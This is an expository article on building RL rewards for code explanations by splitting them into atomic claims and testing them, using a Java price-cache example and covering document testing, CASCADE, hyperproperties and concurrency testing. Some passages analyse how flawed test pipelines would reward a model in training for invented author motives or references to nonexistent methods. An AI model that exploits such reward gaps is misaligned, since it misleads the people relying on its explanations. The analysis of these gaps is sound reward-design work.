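# Claims About Code That Cannot Be Turned into Executable Tests

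## Code explanations, atomic claims and the tests built from them

A code explanation is a natural-language text that describes what a piece of code does, how it does it, or why someone wrote it that way. Programmers have long written explanations as comments and documentation. Language models now write them too, and get some of them wrong. One way to make a model more accurate is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a program gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To reward accuracy, the program needs a way to check whether an explanation is true. Code allows an unusually direct check because it can be run. If an explanation states that a function returns zero for an empty list, a computer can call the function with an empty list and compare the result with zero.

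Many claims about code cannot be settled by running it. No run of a program shows why its author preferred one data structure to another, and measuring its speed on one machine does not establish its speed on an unspecified machine. An untestable claim is one that no feasible set of program runs can settle, although runs may still provide some evidence about it. Anyone who builds a reward from tests has to decide whether to give such claims no weight, judge them by other means, or replace them with weaker claims that can be tested.

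### From explanation to reward

The model in training receives some code and writes an explanation of it. A second program, normally another language model, splits the explanation into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing and can be judged on its own. For example, "It returns the cached price, or null if there is none" becomes two claims. A test writer, again normally a language model, turns each claim into one or more executable checks, which are programs whose pass or fail counts as evidence for or against the claim. A check is usually a unit test, a short program that calls one piece of code with a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one. An isolated process runs the tests, and a last step turns the passes and failures into the reward.

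Fact-checking of ordinary prose can also involve splitting text into smaller claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that learns to break sentences into subclaims. The system retrieves written evidence for each subclaim, and a verifier model estimates how likely the evidence is to support it. For claims about code, the evidence comes from running a program instead of retrieving text.

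An ordinary unit test checks code against an answer that the programmer supplies, and a failure points to a bug. Here the test checks a claim against the code, which is taken as given, so a failure counts against the claim. An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct; in this pipeline, the expected result must come only from the claim. If the test writer can read the function body, it may copy the code's real behaviour into the test, which then passes even if the claim is wrong.

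A test can also pass because it checks nothing. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, train models to insert assertions into programs, which are conditions that the computer evaluates as the program runs. One useless assertion they cite is that a list has a length of at least zero, which is true of every list. They therefore require an assertion to hold on correct executions and to fail on versions of the program where they have inserted a fault. When they only prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, for assertions, it scored 0.90 for valid syntax, 0.63 for holding on correct code, and 0.26 for catching the faults. *ProgramGym* (2026) includes a screen for the same defect in whole test suites, where some tests assert only that the program terminated.

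The simplest reward is the share of claims whose tests pass. If an explanation makes *n* claims, and for *k* of them every test passes, then

R = k / n.

Trainers already use a similar reward for models that write code. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a solution's reward is the proportion of its unit tests that pass, minus a penalty if it has a syntax error, crashes or runs out of time. Such rewards are still unusual for explanations. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and found that reinforcement learning for code-to-text models typically rewards similarity to a reference text, as measured by BLEU or ROUGE, which count the word sequences that two texts share. They recommend similarity as the main reward for this task, but acknowledge that it captures overlap in wording more directly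 than correctness of meaning. This is a serious limitation if accuracy is the aim, because changing one word can make a true comment false while barely changing the overlap.

The share of passing claims measures only whether the claims are true, so an explanation that makes one safe claim scores 1. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, also check completeness by testing the whole document at once. They give a model the documentation and the surrounding file, with the body of the function removed, and ask it to write the body again. If the new body is equivalent to the old one, the documentation held enough information. Their tool revises the documentation over several rounds until this works, and it succeeded for 53.4% of the functions they tried, as judged by running the projects' tests. But the method cannot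 check sentences that the reconstruction does not need. For example, the documentation could give a false reason for the author's choice of data structure, and the model would still write the same body.

### A price lookup and eight claims about it

Take a small Java class that keeps prices in memory so that it need not fetch them twice.

```java
class PriceCache {
    final ConcurrentHashMap<String, Price> map = new ConcurrentHashMap<>();

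    Price get(String id) {
        Price p = map.get(id);
        if (p == null) {
            p = load(id);
            map.put(id, p);
        }
        return p;
    }

    // load(id) asks the database; it returns null if it finds no price
}
```

A `ConcurrentHashMap` is a lookup table that several threads (parts of a program running at the same time) can use at once. The method `get(id)` reads the table, calls `load(id)` if the table holds nothing for that id, puts the result in the table and returns it. Suppose that a model explains the method and that the splitting step yields eight claims:

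- C1: It returns the stored price when there is one.
- C2: It returns null when `load` finds nothing.
- C3: It is thread-safe.
- C4: It is faster than a synchronized `HashMap` (an ordinary table behind a single lock, which admits one thread at a time).
- C5: The author chose `ConcurrentHashMap` to avoid lock contention, meaning threads waiting for one another's locks.
- C6: The author meant prices never to expire.
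- C7: It is readable.
- C8: It is idiomatic Java, the form that experienced Java programmers expect for this task.

Tests for C1 and C2 take a few lines each.

```java
@Test void c1_returnsStoredPrice() {
    PriceCache cache = new PriceCache() {
        Price load(String id) { throw new AssertionError("load was called"); }
    };
    Price stored = new Price(499);
    cache.map.put("A1", stored);
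    assertSame(stored, cache.get("A1"));
}

@Test void c2_returnsNullWhenLoadFindsNothing() {
    PriceCache cache = new PriceCache() {
        Price load(String id) { return null; }
    };
    assertNull(cache.get("missing"));
}
```

The first test passes, and C1 is true. The test replaces `load` with a version that raises an error, so a `get` that ignored the table and always went to the database would fail.

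The second test fails. `load` returns null, `get` passes that null to `put`, and `put` throws a `NullPointerException` before the method reaches its last line. According to Java's reference page, *Class ConcurrentHashMap*, `put` throws this exception if the key or value is null. C2 is an easy mistake to make because the last line returns `p`, and `p` is null. With a plain `HashMap`, which allows null values, the caller would get null.

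C1 and C2 each name a situation and a result, so the test writer only has to set up the situation and compare the result. C3 covers every order in which the steps of several threads calling `get` might interleave, but a test runs through only some of those orders. C4 doesn't specify a machine, a number of threads or a mix of reads and writes, so whoever writes a benchmark has to choose them. For C5, a test could measure how long threads wait for locks, but the figure would be the same if the author had copied the class from another project without thinking about it. For C6, a test could store a price, move the clock forward a year and get the price back, but it would also get the price back if the author had forgotten about expiry. C7 and C8 concern the text of the program. Renaming every variable to a random string would make C7 hard to defend but wouldn't change any test result.

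So the pipeline has real tests for two of the eight claims, and one of the two passes. The same explanation gets a reward of 1/2 if the pipeline drops the other six claims, and 1/8 if it counts them as failures.

### Document testing on Java comments

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) gave an early description of the method, which they called document testing, in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They used it to detect bad comments, not to train a model, but the steps from text to test results are much the same.

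The researchers took 180 public methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, choosing those with the longest human-written comments to allow a detailed comparison. StarCoder, GPT-3 (in its gpt-3.5-turbo version) and GPT-4 each wrote a comment for every method, 540 in all. The first author checked each comment against the developer's own comment, the method's code and the code of the methods it called, and counted the comment as inaccurate if it contained any false statement. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are old, and their error rates should not be applied to current ones. The labels are also slightly noisy. On the comments that the second author labelled independently, the first author's labels matched the verdict the two reached after discussion 87% of the time.

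Kang and colleagues tried nine existing tools on the 141 GPT-3 comments that they could label unambiguously, and none had a statistically significant relation to the comments' accuracy. Four of the tools detect inconsistency between code and comments (two of these just prompt GPT-3), four measure similarity, BLEU among them, and one is meant to spot wrong answers from ChatGPT. The lowest p-value was 0.156, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and BLEU's was around 0.4. With only 141 comments, a weak relation could have gone undetected, so the tools were probably of little practical use but may still have carried some information about accuracy.

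Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, and a model that judges comments directly may now do much better. Such models still make more errors in one direction than the other. In *CRJudgeBench* (2026), an evaluation that included Claude Opus 5, models judging code-review comments tended strongly to accept them, even when they were false. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, with model judges attaching error labels to generated code comments more often than human experts did.

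Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's errors into four main types:

- Hallucinating intent, where the comment conflicts with the use that the developer had in mind. Their example is a method that sets the compression method for a 7z archive. The developer had written that only four options from a list called `SevenZMethod` currently work: COPY, LZMA2, BZIP2 and DEFLATE. GPT-3 wrote that any option in `SevenZMethod` would do.
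- Hallucinating reference, where the comment points to code that does not exist. For a method called `getOptions`, GPT-3 referred readers to an `addOption` method that the relevant classes do not have.
- Lacking code context, where the error concerns behaviour that sits in other methods. GPT-3 wrote that a returned `Node` object includes start and end locations in the source code, but `Node` has no such fields.
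- Code mischaracterization, where the model misreads code in plain view. GPT-3 wrote that a method throws a `MathException` when a parameter is not positive. The method returns `NaN`, Java's "not a number" value.

The last two types were more common, and tests can often catch them. Kang and colleagues argue that detecting errors of intent and reference generally requires outside knowledge, because a model has no access to what the developer was thinking and nobody can check such a comment without asking the developer.

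The distinction is less clear than that suggests. Which compression options work is a question about behaviour, so a test that wrote an archive with each option might well expose the error. But nothing in the method or its class shows that the restriction exists, so a test writer would have no particular reason to try this. A test that called the missing `addOption` would not compile, which is almost conclusive evidence that the method is missing, but the pipeline ignores tests that do not compile because it cannot count them as passing or failing.

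To build the tests, a model (GPT-3 again) first received the comment and the method's signature (its name and arguments), but not its body. It had to list the testable properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". The prompt, given in *Supplementary Material for “Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments”* (2024), also required the model to quote the excerpt each property was based on. In a second step, the model wrote three tests for each property, with the help of the class's constructors and a few example tests. *CASCADE* (2026), a later tool, also starts by listing testable behaviours.

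The tests then had to become a score. Let p₁ be the chance that a test passes when the comment behind it is accurate, and p₂ the chance when the comment is inaccurate. The test writer may be sloppy, as long as p₁ is larger than p₂. By Bayes' rule, each passing test multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failing test multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(p₁/p₂) leaves a score that rises and falls with those odds:

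score = passes − w × failures, where w = −log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] / log(p₁/p₂).

The paper prints the fraction for *w* inverted, which does not follow from its own derivation but does not affect the experiments. If accurate comments led to passing tests 80% of the time and inaccurate ones 60%, *w* would be about 2.4. The derivation treats the tests as independent, but three tests of the same property are not independent.

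In their experiments, Kang and colleagues tried values of *w* from 1/100 to 100 rather than calculating it. Values above 10 did best, and they used 100 for their main results. At that weight the score amounts to a count of failures, with passes used to break ties. They attribute the success of high weights to their labels: a comment with nine true statements and one false one counts as inaccurate, even though most of its tests pass. That is a good argument for scoring atomic claims one at a time, since passing tests for true claims then can't offset the failures of a false one.

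Tests from accurate comments passed more often (p = 0.002). The difference was clearer when Kang and colleagues counted only the inaccurate comments that misdescribed behaviour, and they excluded the other inaccurate comments, including those with errors of intent, from the rest of the analysis. Their best-known figures therefore cover only the part of the problem that tests suit. Within that part, a cut-off on the score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. The effect is real but modest. If a third of all comments were inaccurate to begin with, about 27% of those kept would still be inaccurate.

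In the best cases, the tests also showed where a comment was wrong. One comment said that an unrecognised column key would return null, but a test using the column "UnknownCol" got an `UnknownKeyException`. This is the same mistake as C2, in a different library. Other tests failed for reasons unrelated to the comment, such as a data file missing from the test environment.

The most relevant failure for untestable claims involved a deprecation notice. The comment correctly stated that a method "is no longer supported and may be removed in a future version," which describes the maintainers' plans rather than any behaviour that could be tested. The prompt had asked for as many testable properties as possible, and GPT-3 still produced one, claiming that using the deprecated method to add a value would not add it. The method did add the value, so the test failed, and this counted against the comment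 even though the comment was true.

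## Why some claims about code have no decisive test

One list that comes back out of order refutes the claim that a function sorts every list, but a thousand lists that come back in order don't prove it, because the next one might fail. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra expressed this in the slogan that testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the slogan, points out that Dijkstra allowed for exceptions. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all, but there are usually too many. A function of two true-or-false arguments has only four possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

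The passing test for C1 in the price-lookup example didn't strictly prove C1, because the claim covers every id and every price, and the test used one of each. The test is still convincing because nothing in `get` depends on which id it receives, so one id can stand for the rest. Most practical testing relies on substitutions like this. Without one, passing tests give much weaker evidence. If a claim is false for one input in a thousand, three random tests will all pass 99.7% of the time, and even 3,000 will all pass about 5% of the time.

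The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something is possible. A single run can confirm that a method can throw an exception, but no number of runs without an exception can show that it can't.

A proof can cover all inputs at once. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions about code, translated its prose into logical predicates, and used a program-analysis tool to check whether the predicates supported the conclusion. The method validated the model's reasoning on 13 of 20 uninitialized-variable errors and caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgments about whether two programs were equivalent. The method did not check that the predicates matched the code, which the researchers left to future work. Someone also has to state the condition to prove, which they acknowledge is hard for open-ended questions.

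### Claims that no single run can refute

A single failing test can refute the sorting claim, but some claims have no such test. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) distinguish safety properties, where something bad never happens while the program runs, from liveness properties, where something good eventually happens. For example, "`get` never returns another item's price" is a safety claim, and "`get` eventually returns" is a liveness claim. No test can refute the liveness claim by waiting, because a call that has hung for a minute might return in the next second.

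By definition, if a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run already violates it, and nothing later can undo the violation. With a liveness property, every finite beginning could still continue into a run that satisfies it. Many everyday claims combine safety and liveness. "`get` returns the right price" means that it never returns a wrong one (safety) and that it does return (liveness). Programmers usually test the liveness part by setting a time limit, which replaces "eventually" with, say, "within five seconds". A test can refute this new claim, but the original claim had no time limit.

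Determinism poses a different problem. Suppose an explanation states that a function always gives the same output for the same input. Any single run is compatible with that, whatever the output is. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a precise account of why. They represent a run as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a program as the set T of all traces it can produce. An ordinary property P is also a set of traces, and the program has the property if every one of its traces belongs to P:

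T ⊆ P.

One bad trace is therefore enough to show that the program lacks the property. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the program has it if T as a whole is one of those sets:

T ∈ H.

Whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the program can produce. One example is observational determinism, a security requirement. If two runs look the same at the start to a user without access to secrets, they must keep looking the same to that user. A single run cannot violate this requirement, because a violation requires a pair of runs.

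Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k finite runs are always enough to expose a violation. They prove that checking it is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the program running side by side. A test writer can do something similar by calling the function twice and comparing the results:

```java
assertEquals(report(input), report(input));
```

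Calling a function twice can disprove the claim that it is deterministic, if the results differ and nothing the function legitimately depends on changed between the calls. The claim may still be false if the results match. Python, for example, normally picks a new random seed for hashing strings each time it starts, so a function that lists a set of strings can return the same order twice in one process and a different order in another.

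Claims about averages are even harder to test. Clarkson and Schneider consider the requirement that the mean response time over all executions stays below one second. No finite collection of slow runs refutes it, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down. A limit on the longest response time in each run is a different requirement. It would be a safety property, so a test could refute it.

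### What runs leave open

For C3, the claim that `get` is thread-safe, the number of possible orders of steps grows very quickly with the number of concurrent calls. If reading the table, loading the price and writing it back are each one indivisible step, two calls can interleave in 20 ways, three in 1,680, and ten in about 4 × 10²⁴. An ordinary test may keep running the same few orders. Specialised tools can control the order, but they still have to deal with the large number of possibilities.

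A benchmark can settle C4, the claim about speed, for one machine and one workload, which leaves every other setting open.

For C5 and C6, more runs would not help. Two programmers could write exactly the same `PriceCache` for different reasons, and every test that passes on one copy would pass on the other under the same conditions. Evidence about the author's reasons has to come from elsewhere, such as a commit message or the author.

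With C7 and C8, two readers can agree about everything the code does and still disagree about whether it is readable or idiomatic. A survey could show what a particular group of programmers thinks, but the explanation didn't specify a group.

Other claims are too vague to test. Le-Anh and colleagues cite a model-generated claim that "the current interval has been handled correctly" in a program that merges intervals. It gives no condition on the program's variables that a test could check, even though it sounds like a claim about behaviour. It could mean that the intervals are in order, or that the last one has the right end point.

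This is a form of the oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the difficulty of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Elaine Weyuker's earlier paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Tools that generate tests from the structure of the code run into this problem constantly. *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025) reports that these tools generally have no information about what the program is supposed to do, so they fall back on generic checks.

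The test writer has to invent an expected result for "handled correctly" or copy one from the code. A precise claim such as C2 avoids this problem because it includes the expected result.

Metamorphic testing compares several runs of a program, so it can sometimes work without an expected result. For example, a tester can check that a function that squares numbers gives the same answer for *a* and −*a* without knowing what that answer should be. But someone still has to know which relation should hold between the runs, and a claim like "handled correctly" doesn't imply one.

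Claims are harder to judge accurately from prose than from tests, even when the prose is fairly precise. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) describes a method for judging whether a change to a program has made an earlier claim about it false. When the researchers rewrote the claims from test functions into prose notes, the method's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) fell from 0.794 to 0.711. Of 604 claims, the method judged 46 correctly only when given the test and 26 only when given the prose. The notes came from tests and were supposed to include names, arguments and return shapes, so the drop could well be larger for explanations that a model writes freely.

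The table applies all this to the eight claims about `PriceCache`.

| Claim | Can runs refute it? | Can runs confirm it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: returns the stored price | Yes, one run is enough | Only for the cases tried | A reason to think other ids behave the same way |
| C2: returns null when `load` finds nothing | Yes, and one did | No, it is false | Nothing |
| C3: thread-safe | Yes, if a run hits a bad order of steps | No | A definition of "thread-safe" and an argument covering every order |
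| C4: faster than a synchronized `HashMap` | Only for a specified setting | Only for a specified setting | A machine, a number of threads and a workload |
| C5: chosen to avoid lock contention | No | No | A record of the author's reasons |
| C6: prices meant never to expire | No, though an expiring price would count against it | No | A design note or the author's answer |
| C7: readable | No | No | Readers, and a decision about which ones count |
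| C8: idiomatic Java | No | No | Agreed conventions or experienced Java programmers |

C3 shows that a claim's testability can depend on whether it is true. If the claim is false, a run may happen to disprove it, but no feasible number of runs can prove it true. A pipeline can't determine in advance which case applies.

### Sorting claims, and two ways to get it wrong

A pipeline can ask a model to label each claim as testable or not before writing any tests. It can instead skip the labels and ask a test writer for behaviours in an "if this, then that" form, as Kang and colleagues did. A claim that doesn't fit the form should then produce no test, but the model may force it to fit, as GPT-3 did with the deprecation notice.

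A forced test can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Such a test passes as often when the claim is false as when it is true, so p₁ = p₂ in Kang and colleagues' notation. The ratio p₁/p₂ is then 1, and the result should not change anyone's estimate of whether the claim is true. But the simple reward, the share of claims whose tests pass, still counts it. Suppose the test for C5 checks that two threads can read the table without waiting for each other. It will pass for this class whatever the author was thinking. The model in training would therefore earn credit for C5 even if it had made up the reason, and training would encourage it to make up more.

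The opposite error is to discard a claim that a test could have refuted. Claims about random output are easy to discard by mistake because nobody can predict the number that a random generator will return, but a test can refute some of them without predicting it. Bogus, a C# library that generates fake data, has a method whose documentation promises a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum. The tool *CASCADE* generated tests with very high minimums, and the method crashed with an arithmetic overflow instead of returning a number.

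Claims that mix a motive with a behaviour are also easy to discard by mistake. "The author used a `LinkedHashMap` so that entries stay in insertion order" makes a claim about intent, but it also claims that entries stay in insertion order, which is easy to test. If the splitting step doesn't separate these claims, a sorter that treats "the author" as a sign of intent will discard both.

How much these errors matter depends on how common untestable claims are, and no published study seems to have measured their share in code explanations. The nearest figure is for lines of code. *How Testable is Business Software?* (2020) analysed 40 open-source repositories with about 8 million lines and classed 21% of lines, on average, as not unit-testable, for reasons that included results a test cannot observe and dependence on files, networks, time or randomness. Another 6% were too trivial to be worth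 testing. The 21% can't be used to estimate the share of untestable claims, because people can make many untestable claims about a testable line, such as claims about why its author wrote it.

### CASCADE and the cost of a missing result

Even when a claim is testable, the tests may be wrong. *CASCADE*, which looks for mismatches between documentation and code, deals with this by generating a second implementation. A model writes tests from a method's documentation, and the tool runs them on the existing code. If any test fails, the model writes a new body for the method from the same documentation, without seeing the old body, and the tool runs the tests on the new version.

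A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code suggests a real inconsistency. If a test fails on both, the test is probably wrong, and the tool ignores it. A test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code casts doubt on the new code, so the tool doesn't report any inconsistency for that method.

The documentation for one method, `startsWithAny`, said that it ignored case, but the code was case-sensitive. A test that checks whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" fails on the existing code and passes on code that follows the documentation. If the model had misread the documentation and written a test requiring the text to start with every prefix on a list, rather than any one of them, that test would fail on both versions.

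Bad tests were common. Methods had 8.4 tests on average, of which 2 failed on both versions and only 0.4 went from failing to passing. Some of the tests that failed on both may be hard cases that both versions got wrong, but a reward that counted every failed test against the explanation would still often penalise it for the test writer's mistakes.

To evaluate the tool, the researchers read 4,474 commits (recorded code changes) from Java projects, looking for corrections to inaccurate documentation. They found 107 methods with corrected documentation and got 71 of them to run. The corrected versions provided 71 consistent pairs of code and documentation. The researchers then added 743 methods from the same classes that the corrections did not change, for a total of 814. The labels on the added methods are less reliable because nobody had confirmed that their documentation was right.

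The next table gives results for the balanced set of 71 inconsistent and 71 consistent pairs. Precision is the share of reported inconsistencies that were real, recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the method reported, and specificity is the share of consistent pairs that it did not report. Every method used GPT-4.1 mini. The baselines asked the model directly whether the code and documentation agreed, using two wordings and two amounts of context.

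| Method | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CASCADE*, complete | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| *CASCADE*, without the second implementation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| A single direct question (four versions) | 0.53–0.59 | 0.29–0.67 | 0.42–0.81 |
| At least three of the four answers report an inconsistency | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The complete tool gives few false alarms and misses about four inconsistencies in five. Its precision drops when inconsistencies are rarer, and fell to 0.39 when only a tenth of the pairs were inconsistent. In the nine real repositories for which the researchers list findings, 30 reports were right and 44 were wrong, although the researchers mostly used an older model there. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and a current model might do considerably better when asked directly.

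A reward has different requirements from a tool for developers. If an explanation earned 1 when the method reported no inconsistency and 0 when it reported one, accurate documentation would earn 0.97 on average with the complete tool and inaccurate documentation 0.79, a gap of 0.18. Without the second implementation, the averages would be 0.63 and 0.41, a gap of 0.22. The direct questions give gaps of 0.09 to 0.12. On these figures, tests separate accurate from inaccurate documentation better than direct questions do. The second implementation doesn't widen the gap, though with only 71 pairs of each kind, the difference between 0.18 and 0.22 means little. It does prevent most of the cases in which accurate documentation would wrongly earn 0.

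The second implementation also can't make a vague claim decisively testable. When the researchers examined the false alarms on the balanced set, they found that the generated tests and code were based on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation didn't specify.

The way *CASCADE* handles tests that don't compile is a bigger problem for a reward. The model gets three attempts to repair them, and if they still don't compile, *CASCADE* reports no inconsistency. This default suits a tool meant to avoid wasting developers' time, because the developer sees no report. A reward with the same default would score the claim as if it were true.

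For example, of the eight claims about `PriceCache`, C1 passes its test and C2 fails. If the tests for the other six don't compile and the pipeline scores each claim separately, the reward is 7/8 if those six count as passes and 1/2 if they are dropped. The result could be worse if the pipeline followed *CASCADE* more closely, because the tool puts all the tests for a method into one class. If an explanation mentions a method that doesn't exist and a test calls it, that test can stop the whole class from compiling. If the repairs fail, the test that C2 would have failed never runs, and the explanation gets the full reward. Training could then teach the model to mention methods that don't exist.

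One alternative is to allow a third verdict, "undecidable", as *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) does. A test generator called EvoSuite runs a method and records its results as assertions, and GPT-3.5 then checks each assertion against the documentation and labels it correct, incorrect or undecidable. In one example, a method that should extract the package name "line" from "line.separator" returned "ine" because of an artificial bug, and EvoSuite recorded "ine" as the expected result. GPT-3.5 answers five times about the assertion and five times about its negation. The average of the ten answers gives a score from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent), with undecidable answers counting as 0.

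The test set had 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of them with incorrect assertions caused by artificial bugs. Treating every negative score as a report of an inconsistency gave a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. Most pairs scored exactly 0, because GPT-3.5 always answered "undecidable" or its answers cancelled out, even though Lee and colleagues had kept only methods whose documentation described both the parameters and the return value. The model may have failed to work out answers that the documentation did determine, so the zeros don't measure how many claims are untestable.

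It is also unclear how much the third label helped. Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the proportion of incorrect assertions, where −1 would be perfect. Adding the label strengthened the correlation slightly, from −0.977 to −0.992, but weakened it from −0.700 to −0.355 when they used only the questions about the original assertions.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for peer review of research software, goes further and records how much of each claim the evidence supports. In its worked example, a claim about reduced delays under bursty traffic is marked "scoped" because the supporting runs used only synthetic traffic. A claim about performance under packet loss is "partial" because one of the comparison programs failed at the highest loss rate. A claim that the system works on real 5G networks is "unsupported" because the submission contains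 no field data or hardware profile. Under this scheme, a benchmark of C4 on one laptop would make the claim "scoped", and a reward designer would still have to decide how much to reward a scoped claim.

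## Claims about thread safety and nondeterminism

Programmers use "thread-safe" for several different properties. `PriceCache` has some of them and lacks others, so no test can settle C3, the claim that it is thread-safe, until someone picks a meaning.

| Meaning | What it requires | Does `PriceCache` have it? |
|---|---|---|
| No data race | If two threads access the same memory and at least one writes, synchronisation puts the accesses in order | Yes, provided `load` and `Price` have no data races of their own |
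| Atomic operations | Each call to `get` acts as a single step that no other call can interrupt | No |
| Linearizability | Overlapping calls return what they would have returned if they had run one at a time, in an order that never puts a call before one that finished before it began | Not if a price changes in the database at the wrong moment |
| No deadlock | Threads never wait for one another forever | Yes, provided `load` cannot deadlock |

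Data races make a Java program much harder to reason about. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Java program with a data race can behave in ways that no interleaving of its threads' steps would produce. Without data races, some interleaving accounts for everything the program does. `PriceCache` gets this benefit from `ConcurrentHashMap`, which synchronises each `get` and `put` internally.

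A program without data races can still go wrong. Li and colleagues give an example in which one thread waits for a signal from another. If the signal comes before the first thread starts waiting, that thread waits forever. With other timings, the program finishes either normally or with the wrong value in a shared variable.

### Two calls, two loads

`PriceCache.get` leaves a gap between reading the table and writing to it. Suppose two threads request the same item, and its price changes in the database at about that time.

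| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Stored price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds nothing in the table | | None |
| 2 | | Finds nothing in the table | None |
| 3 | Calls `load` and gets 499 | | None |
| 4 | | Calls `load` and gets the new price, 549 | None |
| 5 | | Stores 549 and returns it | 549 |
| 6 | Stores 499 and returns it | | 499 |

There is no data race here, but `get` is not atomic, because thread 2 ran its whole call in the middle of thread 1's. The results aren't linearizable either. If the calls had run one at a time, both threads would have received the same price, because the second call would have returned the price the first had stored. Later callers will also get the outdated price, 499, because nothing in the class ever replaces it in the table.

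If the price hadn't changed, both callers would have received equal prices, and the only sign of trouble would have been an extra database query. Whether that makes the class unsafe depends on whether the extra query matters.

Java has a standard fix, `map.computeIfAbsent(id, this::load)`, which reads, loads and stores as one atomic operation. It would also make C2 true, because it returns null and stores nothing when `load` finds nothing. But some other threads may have to wait to update the table while `load` runs.

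Once someone has noticed the double load, an ordinary unit test can force it to happen.

```java
@Test void c3_loadsEachPriceOnce() throws Exception {
    CountDownLatch loads = new CountDownLatch(2);
    PriceCache cache = new PriceCache() {
        Price load(String id) {
            loads.countDown();
            try { loads.await(1, TimeUnit.SECONDS); }
            catch (InterruptedException e) { }
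            return new Price(499);
        }
    };
    Thread first = new Thread(() -> cache.get("A1"));
    Thread second = new Thread(() -> cache.get("A1"));
    first.start();
    second.start();
    first.join();
    second.join();
    assertEquals(1, loads.getCount());   // 2 minus one load
}
```

The replacement `load` holds the first thread for up to a second, which gives the second thread time to arrive. The test fails on the current class and passes with `computeIfAbsent`. But it tests the narrower claim that `get` loads each price once. A test writer who sees only C3 and the method's signature has little reason to think of it. A more obvious test would call `get` from several threads and check that nothing crashes. It would pass, so the explanation would earn credit for C3.

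### Repeated runs and controlled schedules

A tester who doesn't know which order of steps to force has to search for one. Testers usually rerun concurrent tests many times to see whether an assertion fails, according to Li and colleagues, who consider this approach neither effective nor reproducible.

In `PriceCache`, 18 of the 20 ways that two calls can interleave cause a double load. Only the two orders in which one call finishes before the other starts avoid it. A test that chose an order at random would catch the problem nine times out of ten, but in practice the order depends on timing. If the test replaces the database with a `load` that returns immediately, the first thread will often finish before the second starts, so the test will keep repeating the two harmless orders. In production, where a database query might take several milliseconds, calls would overlap much more often.

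Passing runs put an upper bound on the test's failure rate under the same conditions. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 1,000 passes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to the schedules (orders of steps) that the test machine tends to produce.

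A 2010 experiment shows how misleading the rule can be if a tester forgets this. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues ran Pbzip2, a parallel compression program with a known bug, a million times under heavy load. The bug never appeared, so the rule of three would put its rate below three in a million. When their own scheduler chose which thread ran next, the bug appeared in 70% of runs.

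Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), depends on the depth of a bug, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. The double load has a depth of 2: thread 1 must read the table before thread 2 writes to it, and thread 2 must read it before thread 1 writes. To look for bugs of depth d, PCT works as follows:

1. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked.
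2. It picks d − 1 random steps in the run. When a thread reaches one of these steps, its priority drops below all the initial priorities.

PCT triggers the double load if the higher-priority thread reads the table and then drops in priority before it writes. The other thread runs its entire call between the read and the write.

If a program has at most n threads and k steps, each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

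1 / (n k^(d−1)).

For 2 threads, 100 steps and a bug of depth 2, this bound is 1/200, or 0.005. The chance of missing the bug in N independent runs is then at most 0.995^N, so 598 runs give at least a 95% chance of finding it. Only synchronisation operations need to count as steps, which can make k much smaller. If two calls to `get` contained ten of them in total, the bound would be 0.05 per run, and 59 runs would be enough.

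The bound is a worst case, and PCT often does better. For Pbzip2, the bound guaranteed only about a 0.0001 probability of finding the bug. A scheduler that instead flips a coin at every step can do very badly even on simple bugs. If a bug appears only when one thread runs 50 steps before the other starts, the coin has to land the same way 50 times in a row.

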